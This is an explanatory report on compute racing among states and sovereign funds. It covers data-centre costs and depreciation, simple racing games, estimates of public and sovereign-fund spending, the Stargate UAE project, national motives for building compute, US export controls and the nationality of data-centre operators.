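# Compute racing among states and sovereign funds

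## What is a compute race, and what would count as building too much?

In a compute race, states build computing capacity for artificial intelligence partly because rival states are building it. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments in the Gulf, Asia, Europe and North America now pay for some of this capacity themselves or back the companies that build it. When they do so to have the capacity under national control, it is usually called sovereign compute. State-owned investment funds, known as sovereign funds, also take part, including Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. A single large site can cost tens of billions of dollars, so it matters whether rivalry pushes states to buy more than their own interests justify. Some observers worry instead that most states are building too little. Judging either claim requires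 the same standard for how much capacity is enough.

### What compute consists of, and why it ages

The technical inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the easiest of these for governments to act on. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but a chip is a physical object that somebody has to make, ship and install. Very few companies can make one. The research group Epoch AI reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Governments can therefore buy compute, count it and withhold it from each other.

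An AI data centre is a group of buildings that house these chips and keep them powered and cool. The chips sit in racks a little over two metres tall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes an Nvidia rack with 72 chips that draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips and expel the heat through large outdoor chillers. By Epoch AI's figures, the AI chips use roughly 40% of the site's power at peak load, and the rest goes to other parts of the servers, networking, cooling and losses. The industry measures sites by power, and the largest now reach about a gigawatt, roughly Seattle's average electricity use.

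Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers, meaning the AI chips and the machines around them, account for 60% of the total cost of ownership. Newer hardware looks more expensive. The manufacturer Foxconn expects a cost of up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

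Servers also lose value much faster than the buildings that house them. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar of chip spending buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. If that pace holds, a buyer three years from now could match the performance of $1 billion of today's chips for about $300 million. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs, because rivals with newer machines can do the same work for less.

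The equipment's useful life is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported one analyst's estimate of about three years, against 40 to 45 for steel mills and rail tracks. It also reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders five to six years. Amazon had already cut its own assumption for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development in a filing that Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* reproduces. Rental markets have since supported the longer estimates. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a shortage in 2026 reversed the expected slide in rents for older chips, and Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes rental contracts that run into 2029 for chips launched in 2020. But those prices reflect the shortage, which a wave of state-backed building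 could end. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

A state's needs also depend on whether it wants to train models or run them. Training a leading model means running tens or hundreds of thousands of recent chips together for weeks, usually at one site. Half of the leading chip designs that Epoch AI studied had dropped out of frontier training within 3.9 years of their release. Running a finished model, called inference, is less demanding. Operators can spread the work over many sites and use older chips. SiliconANGLE suggests a chip might spend two years in training, two serving users live, and two on bulk jobs where speed matters little. The data centre can also be far from its users, because a signal crosses from Texas to New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, by Epoch AI's arithmetic, while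 a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand words.

Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, concludes that a government should decide what it wants to do with AI before it plans its infrastructure. Hosting a ready-made open model for a few public services takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train a frontier model. Without a stated purpose, it is hard to judge whether a capacity target is too high or too low.

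### How a state pays

Companies own most of this hardware. They held about 80% of the computing power in large AI systems in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, which reported on a survey of 500 systems. The survey itself, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers only 10–20% of world capacity, so the exact share is uncertain. Ownership understates the role of governments in any case, since a state has at least six ways to put money behind a data centre:

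- It can spend from its budget. India funds public computing capacity this way through its IndiaAI Mission, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes.
- It can subsidise a private builder or forgo tax. Most American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, Epoch AI notes.
- It can guarantee a loan, which means promising to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. The promise may cost nothing for years and then a great deal at once.
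- It can direct a company that it owns, such as a telecoms operator or a utility, to build.
- It can promise to buy a set amount of computing time, so that the builder has a customer before it has a building.
- It can invest through a sovereign fund, which takes a stake in a project or a company and normally expects a return. The Gulf agreements with American firms pair Gulf funding with American technology, in the account of CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*.

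Subsidies for chip factories are a related but separate matter. Späth reports that the United States agreed to give TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona plants. But the chips made there can end up in any country allowed to buy them.

The choice of funding channel affects how soon anyone notices a mistake. A legislature can see a budget line every year. A bad loan guarantee may go unnoticed until the borrower fails, and a state company can keep an idle data centre on its books for a long time.

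### Two meanings of "too much"

People who say that states are overbuilding can mean that a state has built more than is best for itself, given what its rivals have. They can also mean that several states have built more than the joint optimum, the amounts of capacity that would serve them best if they chose together. States can exceed the joint optimum even when each one chooses sensibly given what the others are doing.

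Two states might be best off jointly if each built one gigawatt, even though each would do best for itself at 1.5 gigawatts, given the other's plans. Suppose one of them builds two. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year, so the step from one gigawatt to 1.5 costs that state a little over $4 billion a year. It cannot save this money by cutting back alone, because it would lose more to its rival than it saved. The step from 1.5 to two gigawatts costs the same again, but the state could have avoided this loss on its own. Its forecasters may have expected customers who never came, its leaders may have wanted the prestige of a record-breaking site, or the officials in charge may have stood to gain from a project that left the public worse off.

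Only the step from one gigawatt to 1.5 is a coordination problem, a situation where states that choose separately end up worse off than they could by choosing together. A treaty might get both states back to one gigawatt, but a state that has misjudged its own demand needs better forecasts and auditors more than it needs an agreement with its rival.

### Three small games

A simple game shows the difference. Suppose two states, A and B, would each gain $6 billion a year, after costs, from a modest building programme. A large programme costs $4 billion a year more. For simplicity, assume the extra capacity is valuable only as a lead over the rival. If one state builds big alone, it gains a lead and the other loses something. If both build big, the leads cancel and each has spent the extra $4 billion for no gain. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

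In the mildest case a lead is worth 3 and falling behind costs 3. Each cell gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 6 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. Holding back is better either way, and the same goes for B. When both hold back, neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. This is called a Nash equilibrium, and here it is also the joint optimum. A state that races anyway is building more than is best for itself, though from abroad this would look just like a compute race. It can still happen if, say, opening a vast campus brings a minister political credit worth 2. Racing then gives the minister 7 instead of 6, or 4 instead of 3, while the public loses 1 in both cases.

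Now suppose a lead is worth 6 and falling behind means a loss of 6. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced than that both did.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, which is the only Nash equilibrium. Neither state has made a mistake, but each gets 4 less than if both had held back. Promising to hold back does not help much, since each side would gain by breaking its word. The states would need some way to check on each other and penalize cheating.

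Finally, suppose that a state still loses 6 by falling behind but gains only 3 by taking the lead. Such a state fears a rival's lead more than it wants its own.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by holding back if it expects B to hold back (6 against 5), and by racing if it expects B to race (2 against 0). This is a trust game, also called an assurance game or a stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Good information about the rival's plans could be enough to keep both states at a payoff of 6, which it could never do in the prisoner's dilemma.

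These small tables leave out several features of real decisions. States choose how much to build, not just whether to "race" or "hold back", they choose repeatedly, and extra capacity has uses besides competing with rivals. The tables also ignore benefits that cross borders. If one state's data centres make computing cheaper for its neighbours, states that choose separately can all build less than would be best for them jointly.

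### The two leading powers and everyone else

These games fit some states much better than others. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure is uncertain because of smuggling. The group's median estimate of smuggled chips would amount to roughly a third of China's total. All other countries share the rest. Electricity supply also favours the United States and China. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generation and 2.5% of Chinese, but 25% of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

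Späth argues that there are two contests. The United States and China compete for the best models and the most compute, and coming first in that contest may matter a great deal. Other states can get AI that is good enough for most purposes without training a frontier model, because open models, which anyone may download, have tended to catch up with the leaders within months. Späth therefore thinks most governments are playing "the wrong game" by preparing for a frontier competition they cannot win instead of managing their dependence on foreign suppliers. In the terms used above, he is mostly accusing them of building more than their own best choice. His argument depends on open models keeping pace, and he concedes that this could change if the leading companies learn to protect their work.

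The smaller players' stated aims are fairly modest. In CSET's case studies, India combines its own language models with American chips and cloud services, Singapore draws on both American and Chinese technology, and France backs domestic firms that still buy foreign chips. These states mostly want secure access and a share of the industry. Even the wealthy Gulf states can build only as fast as Washington allows. An American approval for one Saudi and one Emirati company covered up to 35,000 advanced chips, while a single gigawatt of data center capacity takes roughly 500,000, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026).

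Späth's division is probably too clean, because states with no hope of leading at the frontier can still race each other for the industry. They then face a true coordination problem, though for a smaller prize. If two neighbours bid for the same foreign data centre with ever larger tax breaks, one of them gets the site and much of the money goes to its owner. Both treasuries might have been better off if the two states had agreed on a ceiling.

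Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They build mainly to compete with one another, but China may have to respond to their capacity whatever the motive behind it. The US government did not choose to build most of that capacity, so it could not simply offer to build less in return for Chinese restraint.

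## How much are governments and sovereign funds spending?

Nobody publishes a world total for public spending on compute. The nearest substitute is the Sovereign AI Index, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, last updated in August 2026. Data on sovereign funds, chip shipments and company budgets fill some of the gaps. But the figures overlap, and many mix past spending with pledges.

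### What CNAS counts

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists 185 projects as of June 2026. It includes a project if a government backs it with "material public investment" in domestic compute, models or data and explicitly ties it to national strategic interests. Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects, AI models 32% and datasets 9%. Infrastructure includes data centres, supercomputers, chip clusters and schemes that give researchers or firms access to computing time.

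The number of sovereign AI projects has grown quickly from one in January 2023. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a commentary, puts the total at 184, with 51 new projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. The latter figure still exceeds the number for all of 2024. Infrastructure's share of new projects rose from 62% to 80% between the two half-years because governments started far fewer projects of other kinds. The number of new infrastructure projects barely changed, from about 32 (62% of 51) to about 33 (80% of 41).

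Some of the index's growth also comes from better searching. Chavez, who co-wrote the index, reports in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026) that the first edition, from April 2026, had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. CNAS has since added about 45, of which at most 41 date from 2026. The rest must be older projects that the researchers had missed.

A few countries account for most of the disclosed government spending on sovereign compute. By mid-2026, 67 countries had at least one project, but the ten largest spenders accounted for roughly 90% of disclosed investment. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan alone accounted for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top tier, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, and 40% of the countries back just one project.

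These totals have serious limits. CNAS leaves out the United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake in a compute race. It also adds together "announced roadmaps", signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, and it warns readers in a note not to treat the totals as a measure of deployed capital. Some projects have no disclosed budget, such as a South Korean language model that the government and the telecoms company SK Telecom funded together.

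Even a disclosed budget may not show how much is being spent on compute. CNAS lists the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud at $3.54 billion, with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the figures given earlier, $38 billion and 500,000 chips per gigawatt, a data centre costs about $76,000 per chip, everything included, so 4,000 chips would cost around $300 million. The other $3 billion or so presumably pays for software, services or later expansion. Counting the whole budget as compute could therefore overstate compute spending by a factor of ten.

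### Money from sovereign funds

Global SWF, a data firm that tracks state-owned investors, has better figures for total spending than for AI. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) counts $278 billion in 562 investments during 2025, a record. The seven largest Gulf funds supplied $119 billion of that. The total includes public pension funds and covers everything these investors bought, from property to video games.

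Sovereign funds' yearly spending on AI could be anywhere from a few billion dollars to $66 billion, depending on how the reported figures are read and what counts as AI. The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026) reports that state-owned investors put $66 billion into "artificial intelligence and digitalisation" in 2025, including $12.9 billion from Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and $6 billion from the Kuwait Investment Authority. But The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait invests $9bn in AI and digital sectors*, which draws on the same report, describes Kuwait's $6 billion as a five-year total for digital investments, with a further $3 billion for AI. If that is right, the $66 billion may also cover several years. Global SWF's own summary gives only $21 billion for AI over six years, or $3.5 billion a year.

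Much of the money also leaves the investor's country. Reuters' *US AI Boom Drew Half of All Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026) reports that state investors put $132 billion into the United States in 2025. In the version WKZO carried, Global SWF's managing director, Diego Lopez, linked the inflow to digital infrastructure, data centres and AI companies. The headline overstates AI's role, because the $132 billion covers every kind of American asset. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund was the year's biggest spender, but it would have ranked twelfth without its deal for Electronic Arts, a video-game publisher. A stake in a Texan data centre may also earn a Gulf fund a good return without giving its government any compute at home.

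### Where the chips are

Chips are easier to count than money, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging and so leave a customs record. Epoch AI's figures for each country's share of AI compute, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, are based on these records. The American share has been rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

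A rough check supports the Chinese figure. Analysts often measure compute in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they use abroad, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips adds 660,000, which brings the total to about 1.8 million, or 11% of the 17.1 million worldwide in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so China's share could plausibly be between 8% and 16%. Federal Reserve staff (2026) likewise treated the Chinese figures in an earlier Epoch AI dataset as lower bounds.

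The customs data also suggest that countries other than the United States and China have more compute than people often assume. On the newer figures, those two countries have about 82%, which leaves 18% for everyone else. The CNAS index opens with a higher figure, 90% of frontier computing power, which comes from the survey behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. That survey covered at most a fifth of world capacity.

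Stanford HAI counts large AI computing clusters that states own outright or share with private partners. It finds 85 in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, 41 in North America and three in the Middle East and North Africa. Yet the Middle East is one of the top two regions by disclosed funding. Europe has many publicly funded research machines of moderate size, while the Gulf has put its money into a few enormous projects, most of them unfinished.

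### From announcement to working machines

Announced plans far exceed actual construction. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts in gigawatt-scale plans across the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. At Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt, building all of it would require about $900 billion up front. Private developers are behind some of these plans, and many of the plans will probably be scaled back or delayed.

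Following a project through four stages helps show how much of its headline figure has materialized. A sum is announced when someone states it publicly. It is appropriated when an authorized body, usually a legislature, sets the money aside. It is spent when suppliers have been paid, and the capacity is running when customers can use it.

In November 2025 the UAE's AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, said that the country had put $148 billion into AI since the start of 2024. Semafor's *UAE touts $148B investment in AI* (2025) reported that this included 180 billion dirhams (about $49 billion) invested overseas and $27.2 billion for Stargate UAE, a data centre project near Abu Dhabi. Most of the $27.2 billion is very unlikely to have been spent by then, because servers account for most of a data centre's cost. The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026)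 reported what it called the country's first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips only in May 2026.

In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised a one-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. According to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, the cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, and in late October 2026 the first 200 megawatts were still only "expected to operate" that year. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the builder, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, has since finished two buildings for this first phase and is about to test the equipment. The costs below use Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

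| Stage | Capacity | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planned campus | 5 GW | $190 billion |
| Announced Stargate UAE cluster | 1 GW | $38 billion |
| Buildings finished, testing about to start | 0.2 GW | $7.6 billion |
| Running | none yet | – |

Digital Watch's *Stargate UAE marks a bold $30bn leap in AI infrastructure* puts the official price of the one-gigawatt cluster at more than $30 billion. This is lower than the $38 billion figure, and the difference may depend on which equipment each figure includes. The $7.6 billion figure assumes that the first phase has all its chips, so actual spending on that phase may be lower. The table has no row for appropriated money because the UAE does not publish precise figures, as the essay *United Arab Emirates* notes. That row would often be the most informative one for a country whose parliament votes on each budget.

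The later phases may not be built as originally planned. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Iran named the site as a target during the 2026 war and that the UAE plans to replace the single campus with smaller, hardened sites around the country. Spreading out and hardening the sites will probably raise the cost per gigawatt, so spending could rise while capacity falls behind plan.

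The same project shows how one investment can be counted in several totals. OpenAI's agreement with the UAE paired the Abu Dhabi cluster with Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. MGX, an investment vehicle that Mubadala and G42 helped to found, is also one of the four initial equity funders of the US Stargate project, which has a headline value of $500 billion. If MGX put $1 billion into a site in Texas, the UAE could count it as Emirati AI investment abroad, Global SWF could count it as a deal by a state investor, and Stargate would count it towards its $500 billion. Adding up the three totals would count the same $1 billion three times.

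### What the companies spend

The large American technology companies outspend all of these governments. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the companies' 2026 spending on compute clusters at about $670 billion, or 2% of American GDP. Planned spending has since grown. The figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) add up to about $740 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone, although not all of that is for AI.

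Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy expected companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026. Subtracting the $670 billion leaves about $330 billion. Three Chinese companies, Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba, account for perhaps $111 billion of that, according to a Bernstein Research forecast quoted in *Weekly*. That leaves around $220 billion for all other companies and all governments. These estimates come from different analysts who differ in what they count, so the $220 billion could be off by tens of billions. Still, direct public spending on compute is very unlikely to exceed about a fifth of the total.

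### What Washington and Beijing contribute

The US federal government pays for little of this directly. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 alone. In November 2025 a presidential order launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. The government also funds computing time for academic researchers.

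Most of what the government does, however, falls outside contracts and grants. An executive order of July 2025 sped up federal permits for large data centres and opened federal land to them, and the Department of Energy picked four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private developers. In November 2025 the department lent $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy. The government also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, paying mainly with subsidies it had already awarded. The largest subsidy for data centres themselves may be state tax relief. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, typical state tax incentives are worth roughly $300 million to the owner of a 100-megawatt site over its life.

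In China the national government is more involved, though its spending is harder to see. In 2022 it chose eight regional computing hubs to steer new data centres towards the western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. It left much of the building to local governments and companies. State-owned firms run the electricity grid. In 2024 the finance ministry and state banks put 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) into the third round of a national chip fund, which buys stakes in chipmakers rather than data centres. China has 85 state-backed clusters, more than any other region, but many are probably small or dated, given that the country has only 10% of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that even Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has just 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

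### Are companies the ones racing?

Ownership figures support the view that the compute race is a contest among companies, with states as little more than hosts and customers. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Their share grew even as sovereign projects took off. Many of those projects also make governments customers of American firms, since Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks.

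For the United States I think the objection is largely right.

Amazon and Microsoft would be building at close to their present pace without the Genesis Mission or the loan for Three Mile Island. In their case, public policy mostly affects how fast they can build and where.

The objection is weaker in the Gulf, where company and state are hard to separate. Mubadala, a state fund, set up MGX together with G42 and a government council. State money also funds some spending that looks private, including the American Stargate, in which MGX has a stake. Chip ownership is an imperfect guide as well. Epoch AI cautions that its data record who owns the chips, and that most leading AI developers run their models on chips owned by others.

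A public project can greatly change a country's total AI computing capacity if the big companies have built little there. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea as of June 2026. Whether one of these countries has such a concentration may depend on whether its government pays for a large cluster.

States can also compete hard to host data centers while spending very little. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million, a larger loss than if electricity prices doubled. Faster permits and grid connections therefore attract builders more effectively than most subsidies. India ranks fifth among the countries in the model, and cutting its delay by a year would move it to second, ahead of the United States. Such a reform might cost the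 Indian treasury almost nothing, and it would not appear in CNAS's totals.

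## Why do governments want compute at home?

Governments give six main reasons for paying for compute: protection against being cut off, military and intelligence use, industry and jobs, language and culture, bargaining power, and prestige. Only some of these can drive a race, because in a race a state builds partly in response to its rivals' capacity. The test for each motive is whether the state would want less compute of its own if its rivals lost all their data centres overnight.

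| Motive | Does its value depend on what rivals own? |
|---|---|
| Protection against being cut off | Hardly; it depends on what suppliers might do |
| Military and intelligence use | Largely, except for keeping secrets |
| Industry and jobs | Partly; winning a share of the industry does, using AI at home does not |
| Language and culture | No |
| Bargaining power | Mostly |
| Prestige | Almost entirely |

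### Which motives can drive a race?

Military AI is worth more when the opponent lacks it. An air force that plans its missions twice as fast gains little if the enemy's does the same. Governments also want compute at home to keep military data secure. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and a Brussels think tank, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out that a government that analyses military data on a foreign company's cloud may fear leaks or remote interference. A secure site at home would solve that problem, and its size would depend on the ministry's own workload rather than on what rivals have.

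The economic motive also has two parts. Governments want AI to help their economies, and many also want to rank above other countries. Japan hopes that AI will make up for its shrinking workforce, according to a review of national strategies by the London think tank Chatham House. Those gains would not disappear if South Korea automated too. But Vietnam aims to be among the top four Southeast Asian countries in AI by 2030, and Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand each hope to become a leading AI hub. One country can rise in a ranking only if another falls, so these goals encourage countries to race.

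Language and culture give governments a reason to build national models, but not to race for compute. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 said that South Korea and Japan dispute the ownership of Dokdo, islets that South Korea regards as its own. The answer spurred Korean efforts to build national models, which would be just as useful to Koreans if Japan had no data centres. Such models also need little hardware. CNAS reports that SK Telecom trained its government-backed model on at most 1,536 chips over about 73 days. A one-gigawatt site holds roughly 300 times as many chips, so a wish for AI that speaks the national language cannot explain plans on that scale.

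A state's bargaining power depends on how few others can offer the same thing. According to Chatham House, the UAE used its cheap electricity and public wealth to secure Stargate UAE. It would have had less bargaining power if several other states had offered the same. Tanner and colleagues add that some governments hope a domestic AI industry will give them more say over international rules. Prestige depends even more on what other states have, since the largest data centre in a region brings little prestige once a neighbour opens a larger one.

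Most strategies mix these motives, and governments have reasons to present one as another. For example, a minister who wants a data center for prestige can justify it on security grounds. The stated reasons therefore show what could drive a race, but they are weak evidence of how much capacity each motive accounts for.

### How export controls create a reason to build

Domestic compute works like insurance against losing access to foreign AI services. Suppose that losing those services for a year would cost a country $10 billion, and that its government puts the chance of this at 5% a year. The expected loss is $500 million a year. At Epoch AI's typical rate, a 100-megawatt data centre costs about $850 million a year. If ordinary customers pay $600 million of that, the government pays the remaining $250 million, which is a fair price if the site would prevent half of the loss.

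The losses and odds here are invented, but the neighbours' capacity is not part of the calculation. A neighbour with spare machines might even reduce the need to build, because the government could rent there instead. The value of the protection depends on the chance of a cut-off. If a new American rule leads the government to raise its estimate of that chance from 5% to 10%, the protection is worth twice as much.

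Governments have had reason to revise that estimate several times as American export controls changed. The controls began in October 2022 and at first targeted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A year later the United States extended the equipment controls to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In November 2023 it began to require licences for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in China, even to its offices elsewhere, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

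In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing requirements. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* notes that the rule also covered the weights of closed AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Countries and companies that accepted certain security conditions would get easier access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that, amid protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

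The United States then relaxed some controls on chip sales to China but restricted foreign access to AI models. In January 2026 it began to consider some chip sales to China case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal. The eligible chips included Nvidia's H200, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Five months later, *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading developer, to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

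The earlier controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but not from renting them in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, said the November 2026 rule was meant to stop such remote arrangements from undermining the limits on physical shipments. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of a performance measure on which an H100 scores about 16,000, so about 750 H100s reach it. Linked data centres count together. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

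A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the Commerce Department considers the risk of the chips reaching unauthorised users unusually high. American companies that build there are exempt if their suppliers report on the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence rules.

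Brazil shows why a government might find dependence on foreign computing infrastructure alarming. Its science ministry plans to spend about one billion reais on a public supercomputer, partly to reduce that dependence. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, reports that the purchase may now need an American licence, although the rule cites no specific case of chips being diverted through Brazil. A Brazilian company would also need the licence, but an American competitor building in Brazil would not. In under two years, the United States announced a licence requirement for Brazilian buyers, dropped it and then introduced a new one.

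CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) argues that many countries are developing their own AI to hedge against this kind of change, or against Washington using their dependence as leverage. Controls meant to slow China thus give Brazil, which is not racing anyone, a reason to build. Chinese companies could also rent data centres in third countries, which led to tighter controls, and these make those countries keener to have compute that Washington cannot reach.

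It is hard to tell how much building export controls have caused. CNAS dates the first project in its index to January 2023, three months after the first chip controls but also two months after the release of ChatGPT, which would have interested governments in AI anyway. A country that wants more compute because of the controls may also end up with less, since they restrict the chips it needs. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and analysts expect closer scrutiny to slow that growth. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the new US rules could end the region's boom.

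The first official responses were conciliatory. Malaysia told its data centres to comply with the rule. Singapore defended its record as a trusted business hub and began talks with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Both countries have large data-centre industries that run on American chips, and in the short term they have more to lose from a quarrel with Washington than from the rule.

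### Does a data centre at home bring control?

A state that builds compute for protection needs to know who could still switch the machines off or read the data. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined one part of this question, the nationality of the companies that operate data centres. They used news reports, government announcements and industry sources to identify 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. Few projects disclose their chip counts, so the researchers used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

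| Operator | Share of value, all projects | Share of value, AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic operator (outside China) | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 36% | 25% |

The operator matters because a government can claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over its territory. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets authorities compel American companies to hand over data they store in other countries. Chatham House finds growing concern about this power even among allies, and a Canadian government paper warned in November 2025 that it put the country's control over its data at risk. Richardson and colleagues distinguish claims of authority from actual control, which also depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates.

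Their figures probably understate domestic control. Large American cloud companies are easy to recognise, and the researchers treated them as operators by default before checking each case, so the projects with no identified operator may well be disproportionately local. If all of them were, domestic operators would account for 47% of the total value and 44% of the AI value. The search prompt also asked about partnerships with large companies, which may have turned up more foreign involvement than a neutral search would have. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the current sovereign projects began. Even on the reading most favourable to domestic control, American companies operate projects that account for about half of the value.

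Many of the government-backed projects in CNAS's newer index also depend on American suppliers. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Oracle, for example, operates the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud. CNAS concludes that a country that builds a national data centre to avoid American clouds only shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology.

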